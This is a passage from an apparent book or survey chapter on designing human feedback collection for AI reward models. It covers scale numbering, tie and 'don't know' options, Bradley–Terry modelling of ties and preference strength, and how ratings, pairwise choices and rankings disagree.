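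A later experiment, Bottoni and Aizpurua's *Between two minds* (2025), found the opposite. In it, 3,345 people in Hungary, Portugal and Great Britain answered five questions about the effects of climate change, using a scale from "extremely negative" to "extremely positive". When asked about the effect on people in the world, 82 percent chose a step below the midpoint if the scale ran from −5 to +5, compared with 71 percent if it ran from 0 to 10. The averages for all five questions were also more negative on the −5 to +5 scale, by a modest 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. Bottoni and Aizpurua suggest that people used the negative numbers to signal how serious they thought the problem was. If the direction of the effect depends on the topic, a developer cannot correct for the numbering with one fixed adjustment.

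Schwarz and his co-authors advise starting a scale at zero if it measures the amount of one quality, and running it from negative to positive if it measures a position between two opposites. By that rule, a scale from −3 to +3 suits a comparison of responses A and B, because the two ends are opposites and zero means no preference. It is less clear which scale suits a rating of a single response's helpfulness. An annotator who sees "not helpful" beside a −3 may reserve that rating for harmful answers.

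### What people infer from the range of options

*Response scales*, a 1985 paper by Schwarz and others, reports an experiment in which 132 adults said how much television they watched each day. One list of options ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than 2½ hours". A second ran from "up to 2½ hours" to "more than 4½ hours". Of the people given the first list, 16.2 percent reported watching more than 2½ hours, compared with 37.5 percent of those given the second.

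Schwarz and Hippler (1990), in *Response alternatives*, explain that people do not remember each evening of television separately, so they estimate, assuming that the middle of the list represents a typical person. The effect of the list disappeared when people could first refresh their memories with a programme guide. People who had used the low list also later described television as more important in their leisure time, apparently because a tick near the top suggested that they watched more than most.

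The range can also change which events people think the question is about. Schwarz and Hippler describe an experiment that asked people how often they felt "really annoyed". People given a list of low frequencies later gave more extreme examples of their annoyances than people given a list of high frequencies, apparently because they assumed that a question about rare events must refer to serious ones.

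Annotators who are asked how many errors a chatbot's answer contains can count them in the text, which should help, as the programme guide did. But they still have to decide what counts as an error. They may take options from "0" to "3 or more" to mean that the developer has factual mistakes in mind, and options up to "20 or more" to mean that typing errors count as well.

People also tend to stay within the list they receive. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) describes an experiment by Schuman and Presser on what people most want in a job. When people were offered five options, 59.1 percent chose important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment, and only 1 percent went outside the list. When people answered in their own words, only 21.3 percent gave an answer comparable to that option, and nearly 60 percent gave one that fitted none of the five.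 If an annotator must choose a reason for rejecting a response from "inaccurate", "unsafe" and "too long", the data will probably contain few complaints about condescension.

### The number of points, their labels and sliders

Survey researchers usually advise using rating scales with seven points, give or take two. Schwarz and Hippler cite evidence that seven does best on reliability, on the share of undecided respondents and on people's ability to tell the points apart. They also cite a 1990 study by Krosnick and Berent in which scales with a verbal label on every point were more reliable than those labeled only at the ends.

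A drawback of verbal labels is that people may disagree about how strong a phrase such as "somewhat favor" is. *Should I label all scale points or just the end points* notes that numbers at least convey equal steps, although people interpret numbers differently too. Adding an option can also change how people use the existing ones. Some people avoid the ends of a scale, so adding "vastly better" beyond "much better" may lead more of them to choose "much better".

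A slider removes the need to decide how many points a scale should have, but people may find it harder to use. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) compared two ways of teaching a robot by judging pairs of its movements. People either chose one movement or pressed "About Equal", or they moved a slider to show how strongly they preferred one. They found the buttons slightly but consistently easier to use, and rated the two formats similarly, with no significant difference, on how well they could express themselves. The study reports a quantitative advantage for the slider in learning, but people's ratings of the resulting movements did not differ significantly between the formats.

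A rating scale with more positions does not always collect more information. If an annotator gives one response 71 and another 68 on a 100-point slider, she may have noticed a real difference or may just have placed the slider imprecisely. A developer can check by showing her some of the same responses again after she has forgotten her first ratings.

### Whether to offer a middle option

Many more people give a neutral answer when the question offers one. Kalton and Schuman report that offering a middle option raised the share of neutral answers by 10 to 20 percentage points in experiments by Presser and Schuman, and by 15 to 49 points in experiments by Kalton and others.

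When a midpoint draws extra neutral answers, the balance between people for and against changes only if those answers come disproportionately from one side. In Presser and Schuman's experiments, they came from both sides in proportion, so the balance stayed the same. The balance did change in two of the three comparable experiments in Kalton's series.

A neutral answer can mean that someone holds a moderate view, has no view, or doesn't want to make the effort to work out which way she leans. *Middle alternatives revisited* examines to what extent people use "neither/nor" answers to say "I don't know".

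Removing the middle option can change people's choices as well as reveal their hidden leanings. *Coping with Ambivalence* (Nowlis, Kahn and Dhar, 2002) reports six studies of consumer judgments in which people without a neutral option favoured whichever product was better on the more important attribute. The effect was larger for products with strong good and bad features than for products that were average in every way. Chatbot responses often mix strengths and weaknesses too. Suppose one response is accurate but cold and the other is kind but vague. An annotator who would have called them equal may choose the accurate one if she has to decide, because accuracy seems easier to defend. The reward model then learns a preference for accuracy over kindness that she did not hold when a tie was available.

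### "Don't know" is a different answer from "equal"

An annotator may judge two responses equally good, or may be unable to judge them, for example because they cannot follow the computer code in either one. The interface in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) had separate buttons for these answers, labeled "same" and "can't tell".

More people give opinions on unfamiliar topics when a survey doesn't offer a "no opinion" option. Kalton and Schuman describe questions about two proposed laws that hardly anyone had heard of. About 30 percent of people gave an opinion when the option was missing, compared with 10 percent or fewer when it was offered. Asking people first whether they had an opinion usually raised the share of "don't know" answers by 20 to 25 percentage points over the standard question. Among those who gave an opinion, the split was usually about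 the same, although the relationships between opinions sometimes changed.

A strongly worded invitation to opt out can also discourage people who do have a view. Schwarz and Hippler report that such wording leads people to expect difficult questions that they don't know enough to answer. In one of their experiments, everyone who first said they had no opinion later answered the actual question, presumably because it was easier than they had expected. An instruction such as "Skip this item unless you are qualified to judge it" might therefore put off raters who could give useful labels.

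Annotators may choose "don't know" less often than survey respondents do. Eckman and colleagues describe a text classification experiment that offered the option to half the annotators. Fewer than 3 percent chose it, and the overall distribution of labels did not change. In another study, annotators could mark labels as uncertain, and the trained model performed poorly on the same kinds of text that they marked more often. Such marks can help a developer find difficult material even when they barely change the labels.

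### How thresholds turn a difference into an answer

A simple model connects these findings to the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose an annotator perceives the true difference between two responses, r_A − r_B, plus random noise that varies from one judgment to the next. The response options divide the line of possible impressions into intervals, and she picks the option whose interval contains her impression. *Optimal Design of Branching Questions* applies this model to a survey question about the US president, with two thresholds separating "disapprove", "neither" and "approve".

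A forced choice between A and B has one threshold, at zero. If the noise follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve similar to the normal one, the chance of choosing A is exactly the Bradley–Terry probability. A tie option replaces that threshold with two, at −t and +t. Writing d for the true difference, the probabilities become:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(t − d))

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(t + d))

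P(tie) = 1 − P(A) − P(B)

The table applies these formulas to a pair in which A is slightly better, with d = 0.4. The last two columns give the difference a reward model would infer from many such judgments, depending on how the developer treats ties.

| Options | A | Tie | B | A's share without ties | Inferred difference, ties discarded | Inferred difference, ties as half a win each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
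| Forced choice | 59.9% | – | 40.1% | 59.9% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Tie, thresholds at ±0.5 | 47.5% | 23.6% | 28.9% | 62.2% | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Tie, thresholds at ±1.0 | 35.4% | 44.8% | 19.8% | 64.2% | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Discarding ties exaggerates the difference because the tie option removes a larger proportion of B's wins than of A's. With thresholds at ±0.5, B loses 28 percent of the wins it would have had in a forced choice, while A loses 21 percent. Wider thresholds increase the exaggeration, although under this model the inferred difference never exceeds twice the true one. Counting each tie as half a win for both responses understates the difference.

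The wording of the tie option affects how large a difference between two responses raters will still call a tie. "Exactly equal" should limit ties to small differences, "about equal" should allow larger ones, and "no difference that would matter to a user" probably allows even larger ones. A developer who changes this wording and discards the ties may therefore change the size of the learned rewards without noticing.

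The order of the two responses is the same in every row of the table, so a reward model used only to choose the better of two answers would be unaffected. The size of the difference in reward matters more in reinforcement learning, where developers usually balance the reward against a penalty for moving too far from the original model, so a larger difference justifies a larger move. Uneven use of ties causes another problem. If annotators call many medical comparisons ties but few comparisons of poems, discarding the ties inflates small differences between medical answers more than small differences between poems.

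This assumes that people press "tie" because the difference looks small. If some press it to save effort or because they cannot judge, regardless of the difference, their ties remove the same proportion of choices for A and for B. A would still win 59.9 percent of the remaining choices, and discarding the ties would only waste those labels. The mixed survey results on middle options suggest that both kinds of tie occur. To help distinguish them, a developer can check whether ties become rarer when one response is clearly worse.

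### The scales AI developers use

Anthropic's early eight-point scale had no tie option, but Bai and colleagues told annotators to choose a button towards the middle when two responses were equally helpful or unhelpful. Before reducing the grades to a binary signal, they dropped every comparison with the weakest available preference, which in effect discarded the ties.

Bai and colleagues also found that the scores of reward models trained on helpfulness data gave accurate probabilities for annotators' choices. But the test comparisons came from the same filtered dataset, so a model could match them well and still overstate how often people would prefer one response if all the near-ties were included.

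For Llama 2, a family of language models from 2023, Meta asked annotators whether the response they chose was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. The last option also covered annotators who were unsure, so it could mean either that the responses were nearly equal or that the annotator didn't know which was better. HelpSteer3-Preference, a dataset Nvidia released in 2025, records preferences on a scale from −3 to 3. Lambert names it among the largest recent sets of human preference data released for models.

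Arena, a public website where users compare chatbots, has offered buttons for "tie" and "both are bad". These let users distinguish two good answers from two useless ones, but the Bradley–Terry formula cannot represent that distinction, because the difference in scores is zero in both cases. PRISM, a research dataset of conversations with people from many countries, had participants rate each response on a slider from 1 to 100, which can record that both were poor.

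Many chatbots also let users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Lambert notes that developers can train on these clicks directly with methods such as Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only a good or bad mark for each response. The clicks don't show how good or bad a response was or how it compares with another, and a mildly satisfied user may not click.

| Scale | How to report near-equality | What the developer keeps or can use |
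|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, eight points | A button near the middle | Direction only, with the weakest preferences removed |
| Llama 2, four degrees | "Negligibly better" or unsure | Direction, and degree through an adjustment to the training formula |
| Five points with a tie | Tie | Degree and ties, unless the developer reduces them to wins |
| Arena | "Tie" or "both are bad" | In its early rankings, both counted as half a win for each chatbot |
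| HelpSteer3-Preference, −3 to 3 | A score near zero | Degree stays in the dataset for others to use |
| PRISM, 1 to 100 | Similar scores for both | Both scores stay in the dataset for others to use |
| Thumbs up or down | No direct way | A good or bad mark for one response |

Feedback is often lost because the learning method cannot represent it. Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, list nine methods for adjusting a system to a person's feedback. Only one of them models indifference, and none models a missing preference. Their study of text summaries and image colours offered all 360 participants an "I don't know" option. When people chose between results or ranked them, the researchers discarded both "I don't know" and indifferent answers for this reason. In the delivery game described earlier, Hatgis-Kessell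 and colleagues also left out every comparison that people had marked "can't tell".

A developer can reasonably leave ties out of the training data, because annotators are least consistent on near-ties and the developer may prefer a smaller set of clear choices. But ties also carry information about which differences don't matter. If annotators repeatedly call a long answer and a short one equal, a reward model trained without those labels has less chance to learn that length alone adds nothing.

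### Training on ties and degrees of preference

A developer who keeps the ties can estimate the threshold along with the scores. In the worked example, the difference can be recovered from the shares for A and B, as long as both are shares of all answers, ties included:

d = ½ [ln(P(A) / (1 − P(A))) − ln(P(B) / (1 − P(B)))]

The two logarithms are −0.1 and −0.9 with thresholds at ±0.5, and −0.6 and −1.4 with thresholds at ±1.0. Both pairs give 0.4. Rao and Kupper proposed this extension of the Bradley–Terry model in 1967. The extension assumes that annotators share the same thresholds. If some call almost everything a tie and others almost nothing, the developer may need a separate threshold for each person.

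Jinghong Chen and colleagues tested the idea in 2024 with direct preference optimisation. Adding tied pairs to the standard method worsened results on translation and summarisation, but versions that gave ties their own probability could use the same pairs without that loss. This supports changing the formula rather than recording each tie as an arbitrary win, though both tasks are narrower than open conversation.

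Training can use the strength of a preference in a similar way. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the difference between the two responses' scores before calculating the penalty, and used a larger margin when annotators reported a stronger preference. Suppose the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the other. The penalty is 0.31 without a margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1, so training pushes the two scores further apart. Meta reported that the margin improved accuracy, especially on pairs with a clear difference. Meta dropped it for Llama 3 in 2024 because the benefit shrank as the data grew.

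*ResponseRank* (2025) reviews other ways to ask annotators how strongly they prefer a response. One method uses a slider from −1 to 1 and treats its position as proportional to the difference in reward. Another asks people to sort responses into tiers, such as good, acceptable and dangerous, and then say how far apart the tiers are. *ResponseRank* itself infers preference strength from implicit signals, so annotators don't have to answer an extra question.

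Asking annotators how strongly they prefer a response gives the developer more information, but that information depends heavily on the response options. Two annotators who agree that A is better may still disagree about whether it is "slightly better" or "better", and adding a label at the end of the scale could change both their answers. Using a fixed margin for each label assumes that the label always represents the same strength of preference. Estimating the thresholds between labels from the data makes a weaker assumption, but the developer can do that only if the stored records include the original answers, including ties, and identify each annotator.

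## Rating one response, comparing two, or ranking several

An annotator may score response B above response A when she reads them one at a time, yet choose A when she sees them side by side. Psychologists call this a preference reversal. It can happen even when she is careful, because scoring and choosing draw attention to different qualities. The classic experiments used gambles, road safety and second-hand dictionaries, not AI responses, so they suggest why annotators' scores and choices might differ, but not how often.

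### Why a score and a choice can disagree

In one experiment in Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic's *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), 173 students chose between pairs of bets with nearly equal expected value. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1, while the riskier bet offered a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. The students later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of the 173 students, 127 (73 percent) set a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. A common explanation is that people asked for a price start from the amount they could win and adjust too little for the odds. Annotators asked for a number may similarly focus on whatever is easy to count, for example by taking off a point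 for each error.

The most important attribute tends to count for more when people choose between options than when they fill in a value that would make the options equal. Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic showed this in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988) with two road safety programmes for a country with about 600 traffic deaths a year. Programme X would cut deaths to 500 at a cost of $55 million, and programme Y would cut them to 570 for $12 million. When people chose between the two, 67 percent picked X. Other people saw the same figures with one missing and filled in a value that would make the programmes equally attractive. Only 4 percent gave an answer that implied a preference for X. For example, someone who says X would match Y at a cost of $40 million must think X is worse at $55 million. Choosing encourages people to look for a deciding reason, such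 as saving more lives, while filling in a number makes them trade lives against money.

Christopher Hsee's *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996) concerns qualities that are hard to judge in isolation. Hsee asked people what they would pay for used music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered $24 on average for the intact one and $20 for the torn one. People who saw both offered $19 for the intact one and $27 for the torn one. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot without a comparison, but anyone can see that a torn cover is bad.

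Chatbot answers have some qualities that are easy to judge alone and others that are easier to judge by comparison. Suppose response A lists eight steps for recovering a deposit in a stiff tone, and response B lists four in a friendly tone. An annotator who reads each response alone notices its tone immediately but may not realise that B leaves out steps, so she might give B a 6 and A a 5. When she sees the two side by side, she notices the missing steps and chooses A.

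Comparisons may not be more accurate than separate ratings. Length is easier to judge side by side, and a longer answer isn't necessarily better. Users normally read one response at a time, so separate ratings may predict their satisfaction better. But users can be satisfied with an answer that leaves out a step they needed, and a developer who cares about such omissions has a reason to prefer comparisons.

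### An early test with chatbot answers

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared the two formats on 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Workers on Mechanical Turk either rated single responses from 1 to 7 or chose the better response in a pair, with ties allowed. The researchers combined the answers of three people in each format and turned the ratings into choices, so a response rated 5 beat one rated 4. The table shows how the 500 comparisons divided.

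| | Choosers: tie | Choosers: response 1 | Choosers: response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Ratings favour response 1 | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Ratings favour response 2 | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The formats agreed in 40.6 percent of comparisons, the sum of the diagonal, and disagreed in 59.4 percent. (The paper's introduction gives 58 percent for people, but in its tables that figure belongs to the AI model GPT-3.5.)

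Ties account for most of the disagreement. In 45.0 percent of comparisons, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. Both formats produced a winner in 41.5 percent, and the winners differed in 34 percent of those cases, or 14.2 percent of all comparisons.

Even so, the two formats gave the same result only slightly more often than chance would predict. Two unrelated sets of labels with these shares of ties and wins would match about 33 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is (0.406 − 0.331) / (1 − 0.331), or about 0.11. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same one 66 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent by chance.

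Some of the mismatch in ties probably came from how the feedback was collected and combined. The choosers' tie button carried the advice "Use Sparingly", while nothing discouraged raters from giving two responses the same score. Raters also gave many responses a 7, the highest score, which left no room to rate a better response higher. When Bansal and colleagues combined ratings, they rounded the average to a whole number, so averages of 5.6 and 6.4 both became 6.

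The experiment also doesn't show that individuals reversed their preferences, because 13 people did the rating and another 13 did the choosing. Differences between these two small groups could explain part of the result. For comparison, a single chooser matched the majority of three others 62.7 percent of the time, counting half a point whenever only one side called the pair a tie. Scored the same way, agreement between the formats rises from 40.6 percent to 63.1 percent (40.6 plus half of the 45.0 percent of pairs with a tie on only one side).

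By that measure, raters and choosers disagreed about as much as one chooser disagreed with the others. Ordinary disagreement between people could therefore account for much of the headline figure, but perhaps not all of it, because the comparison between formats combined three people's answers on each side. Combining answers should have cancelled some individual quirks and raised agreement above the level for a single person.

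Annotators' written explanations suggest that they applied different standards when rating responses than when choosing between them. One instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words. Neither response followed the instruction. Raters gave the first response a 4 and the second a 2, mostly because the second broke more of the rules. But two of the three annotators who chose between the responses preferred the second, one of them because it turned the task into a riddle and the first was "kind of boring". Raters seem to have compared each response with the instruction, while choosers seem to have compared the responses with each other. This is only one example, and the paper's abstract describes the opposite pattern, with people caring more about accuracy when they choose.

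Bansal and colleagues also collected 1-to-7 ratings with both responses on the screen, which separates the effect of the layout from that of the type of answer. These ratings disagreed with the separate ratings in 58 percent of 500 comparisons. That fits Hsee's account, in which seeing the alternative changes a judgment even when the scale stays the same. But without a second round of separate ratings, it is unclear how much of the 58 percent was noise. Disagreements were also more common when the responses were close in quality. Among pairs where one response was rated higher, the average gap was 1.58 points if the choosers agreed and 1.28 if they picked the other response.

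### Each format favoured its own model

Bansal and colleagues also tested how the two formats affect trained models. They had too few human labels, so they trained the reward models on ratings and choices from GPT-3.5. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca generated 64 responses and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. People then judged the selected responses against those of an older OpenAI model, some by choosing and some by rating. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca's win rate.

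| How people judged the result | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on choices |
|---|---|---|
| By choosing | +5.3 | +11.2 |
| By rating | +5.0 | +4.3 |

People who chose between two responses clearly favoured the reward model trained on choices. People who rated responses favoured the one trained on ratings by only 0.7 points, too small a difference to distinguish from chance with 553 instructions. The reversal was clearer when GPT-3.5 was the judge and the researchers used a smaller type of reward model. GPT-3.5 favoured the choice-trained model by 3.4 points when choosing and the rating-trained model by 5.7 points when rating. The same pattern appeared when the researchers converted the ratings into wins and losses and trained both reward models with the same formula, so the training method doesn't explain it.

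Developers who test a model with the same feedback format they used to train it may be measuring the format's influence as well as the quality of the answers. For example, a company might train a model on people's choices between responses and then report how often people choose that model's responses. The human evidence for this effect is limited, because GPT-3.5 supplied every training label and the people who rated responses one at a time barely distinguished between the two models.

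### When the same people rate and choose

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) found much closer agreement in data that Nvidia commissioned. Three to five annotators saw both responses to a prompt, scored each for helpfulness and other qualities on a five-point scale, and then said which was better and by how much. The gap between the two helpfulness scores correlated with the stated preference at 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect match.

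Part of the contrast with the Alpaca study comes from the design. The same person scored the two responses and chose between them within minutes, and could see both throughout. Someone who has just scored two responses 4 and 2 is unlikely to choose the lower-scored one, if only to be consistent. The researchers also kept the three most similar preferences for each pair and removed the pairs with the widest spread. Their result shows that annotators can make their scores and choices consistent, but it doesn't show that separate raters and choosers would agree.

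When both responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators still had a consistent preference in 45.5 percent of cases, so the scores did not capture everything that affected their preferences. Two responses can both deserve "mostly helpful" while one is clearly nicer to read. The preference question also had no option for equally good responses, which pushed annotators to find a difference.

The prompts, responses and annotators were the same for each format, so Wang and colleagues could compare the formats as training data. They tested each reward model on RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 prompts, each with one response already marked as better.

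| Training data and method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness scores | 93.0 |
| Choices, direction only | 91.5 |
| Choices, with stronger preferences weighted more | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness scores first, then weighted choices | 93.7 |

The gap between scores and choices nearly disappeared once training used the strength of each preference, so the developer's decision to discard that strength mattered more than the format did. Combining scores and choices worked best, which suggests that each format records something the other misses. However, RewardBench only tests whether a model can pick the better of two responses, so it can't show whether the scores mean the same thing from one prompt to the next.

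Several more recent comparisons also found that the formats broadly agree. In *Implicature in Interaction* (2025), people gave higher ratings to responses that picked up on a user's implied meaning than to ordinary ones, and new participants chose those responses in 67.6 percent of 290 side-by-side judgments. But the researchers selected the pairs after seeing the ratings, so the figure doesn't estimate agreement for responses in general. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of AI models on executives' decisions, compared evaluators' rankings with orders derived from their rubric scores and from a checklist of requirements. All three correlated positively, though the rankings and rubric scores matched each other better than either matched the checklist. The checklist results also depended less on who filled it in.

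Comparisons may also need fewer people than ratings. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) had five experts judge the aesthetic quality of images and measured how much the final order changed when one expert dropped out. The correlation with the full panel's order was 0.975 for comparisons and 0.953 for ratings. In the top ten, 86 percent of places stayed the same with comparisons and 71 percent with ratings. These figures don't account for how many hours each method takes, and a stable order can still be wrong.

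### What a choice leaves out

A choice records which response won, but not how much the difference matters. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) illustrate this in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* with two models tested on three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and model B has slightly better style on the other two. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, although most developers would rather release model A.

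Collecting more choices for each pair wouldn't solve this. Nearly everyone would reject the response with an obvious spelling mistake in one pair and the response with deadly medical advice in another, so the Bradley–Terry formula could give both pairs the same difference in reward. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method using only choices can always find the model the developer would prefer, because the same choices are compatible with different views about which prompts matter.

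Annotators comparing two responses can also say how much they would pay to replace one with the other. In one study, five annotators did this for more than 25,000 pairs, taking roughly 6 to 10 percent longer than when they only chose the better response. A model trained on these prices predicted new prices with 56 percent less error than one trained on choices. That test favoured the model trained on prices because it measured how well each model predicted prices, but training on prices also improved results on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests.

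Prices are not a neutral measure of value either. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students put higher prices on bets they had turned down than on the bets they had chosen, and here the payments were imaginary. Annotators do at least see both responses and price the difference between them, which avoids the problem of judging a response alone. Their prices also reflect what they think an improvement is worth, which may differ from what the developer or the user thinks.

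Comparisons can also magnify differences that shouldn't matter. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested this with AI models as judges in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*. They rewrote the losing response in a pair to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, without changing its content. This reversed about 35 percent of the judges' choices when they compared the responses directly, and about 9 percent of the preferences implied by their scores when they rated each response separately. When two responses followed their instructions equally well, the judges called a tie in at most 7.3 percent of direct comparisons, but gave equal scores to at least 84.6 percent of pairs when rating the responses separately.

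Scoring responses separately may partly hide such a bias instead of removing it. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), an AI judge of speech gave louder recordings no extra points, yet preferred them in 59 percent of comparisons. A small preference can fail to show up in scores when the scale is coarse or many scores are already near the top. These experiments tested AI models, and human annotators may be less easily distracted, or distracted by other things.

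### How a third response can change the choice

Ranking four responses to a prompt saves reading time, because annotators read each response once and the developer gets six comparisons. But the choice between two responses may depend on the others in the set. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto showed this for consumer products in 1982, and it became known as the decoy effect.

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, illustrate the design with phones. One brand costs $130 and has a quality rating of 40, and another costs $350 and has a rating of 60. The experimenter then adds a decoy, such as a $400 phone with a rating of 55, which is worse than the $350 phone on both price and quality but has a higher rating than the $130 phone. Hardly anyone wants the decoy, but more people now choose the $350 phone, seemingly because its clear advantage over the decoy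 makes it easier to justify.

Later experiments found the decoy effect for cars, computers, shoes and beer, according to *Quantum Operation of Affective Artificial Intelligence* (2023). But Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported in 2014 that it usually appeared when numbers described the products, and mostly disappeared when people saw pictures or tried the products themselves. Chatbot responses are prose without quality ratings, so any decoy effect on annotators could be weak.

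If a third answer to the landlord question listed the same legal steps as A but got one wrong, A would look careful by comparison, while B would have no similar but worse answer to make it look better.

Tripathi and colleagues, again using AI judges, tested whether a third response changes how the other two are ranked. The judges ranked responses A, B and C to a prompt, and then A, B and D. Replacing C with D reversed the order of A and B in 7 to 11 percent of cases when the changing response came last, and in 14 to 17 percent when it came first. The ranking of two responses can therefore depend on what else is in the set, but the study didn't test whether an inferior response helps the one it resembles, because the researchers didn't design C or D as decoys.

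The closest human evidence is harder to interpret. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), people ranked ways of giving students feedback. When they had two options, they ranked writing the feedback from scratch above using an AI model's draft in 60 of 112 rankings. When the list also included feedback from human graders, the AI draft ranked above writing from scratch. But the student work apparently differed too, and participants found the AI's feedback too wordy for correct solutions. This may explain the reversal even if the added options had no effect.

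### Splitting a ranking into pairs

Reward models usually learn from pairs of responses, so developers split rankings into pairs. For InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, Long Ouyang and colleagues (2022) had annotators rank between four and nine responses to a prompt. A ranking of K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, or 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. The Bradley–Terry formula treats each pair as a separate judgment and doesn't account for what else was on the screen.

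The pairs from one ranking are not independent. If an annotator misreads one response and ranks it last out of nine, up to eight pairs will be wrong. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward model overfitted when they shuffled all the pairs together, so they kept the pairs from each prompt in the same training step. That helped with training, but the rankings still didn't show how an annotator would have judged two responses without seeing the others.

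A ranking also hides inconsistency. People comparing pairs sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but someone ranking all three responses can't report such a cycle. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that qualified human evaluators were often inconsistent on difficult items, and that their choices did not always fit a single order. The six pairs derived from a ranking of four responses therefore look more consistent than six separate choices might.

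Asking only for the best of several responses can also teach a reward model to favor the kind of answer annotators choose less often. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this with the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 wrote short answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. GPT-4 also acted as the annotators and chose an informative answer about 70 percent of the time, whether it saw one answer of each kind or one short answer and three informative ones. A reward model trained on the pairs predicted about 70 percent of new choices correctly. One trained on the sets of four was right less than half the time and tended to score the short answers higher.

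The mistake comes from the formula for choosing among several responses:

P(response i chosen) = exp(r_i) / sum of exp(r_j) over all responses shown

The formula assumes that adding a response takes choices from all the others in proportion to their shares, an assumption called independence of irrelevant alternatives. But annotators who want an informative answer will split their choices among several similar ones. If 30 percent of annotators choose the short answer and the rest split evenly among three equivalent long ones, the formula gives the short answer an advantage of ln(3 × 0.3 / 0.7), or 0.25. It then predicts that 56 percent would choose the short answer over a single long one, when only 30 percent would.

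Xu and colleagues suggest that converting the choice into pairs might be more robust. That depends on what the annotators reported. Suppose 100 people each pick the best of the four answers, and the developer records that the winner beat the other three.

| What annotators report | Pairs the short answer wins | Pairs a long answer wins against it | Short answer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best answer only | 30 × 3 = 90 | 70 × 1 = 70 | 56% |
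| A full ranking | 30 × 3 = 90 | 70 × 3 = 210 | 30% |
| The best and the worst | 30 × 3 = 90 | 70 × 3 = 210 | 30% |

Splitting the best-only choices into pairs reproduces the error exactly, because someone who picks one long answer can't also record that the other two long answers beat the short one. A full ranking recovers the right share, and so does asking for just the best and the worst, a method called best-worst scaling. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of research on evaluating generated text, describes this method as efficient and reliable. With four responses, it gives the order of five of the six pairs.

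The example is extreme, with three nearly identical responses and one prompt, and the annotators were simulated. But similar responses are common in practice because developers often sample several from the same model. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) found a related failure in another simulation. When there were two responses, standard RLHF favoured the one the majority preferred. After a third response was added to the data, it favoured the one that had lost. Some real training data does come from people choosing among more than two responses. Community Alignment, a dataset described in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), contains four-way comparisons from annotators in five countries.

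### Choosing a format

According to Lambert, most developers train on comparisons and use any ratings they collect as additional information. He also points out that the chosen response is often just the better of the two, and both may be wrong. A reward model can still learn from such a pair, but the developer can't tell from the choice whether either response is good enough to keep.

Wang and colleagues recommend reward models trained on ratings for filtering data, because a predicted 4 on their scale means a perfectly helpful response, whatever the prompt. Their best Bradley–Terry model, which was trained on comparisons, gave scores from −33.5 to about 2.7 that could be compared only between responses to the same prompt. They consider that model the best choice for reinforcement learning because it was the most accurate.

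| Format | Suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rating one response | Deciding whether a response meets a fixed standard | Misses small differences, and people use the scale differently |
| Choosing between two | Finding which of two similar responses is better | Doesn't show whether either is good, and may magnify trivial differences |
| Choosing and giving a strength or price | Deciding which improvements matter most | People differ in what they mean by "much better" or $5 |
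| Ranking several | Getting many comparisons from limited reading | Other responses may affect each judgment, and one mistake spoils several pairs |
| Picking the best of several | Finding one response to use | Similar responses split the vote |

When there are many responses, the choice of method may depend on how many judgments each one requires. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025), which concerns search results, reports that assessors agree more when they compare items than when they grade them, but the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of items. Ten responses require ten ratings or 45 comparisons, so developers usually collect only a sample of the pairs.

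Converting one format into another is cheaper than collecting both, but the converted data keeps the limits of the original format. UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI ratings, and its successors pair the highest-rated response with a random lower-rated one. Wang and colleagues found in early experiments that pairs built from ratings made comparatively poor training data for Bradley–Terry models. They suspect that people who score responses one by one aren't thinking about how the responses compare.

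## The order of response options and the side on which a response appears

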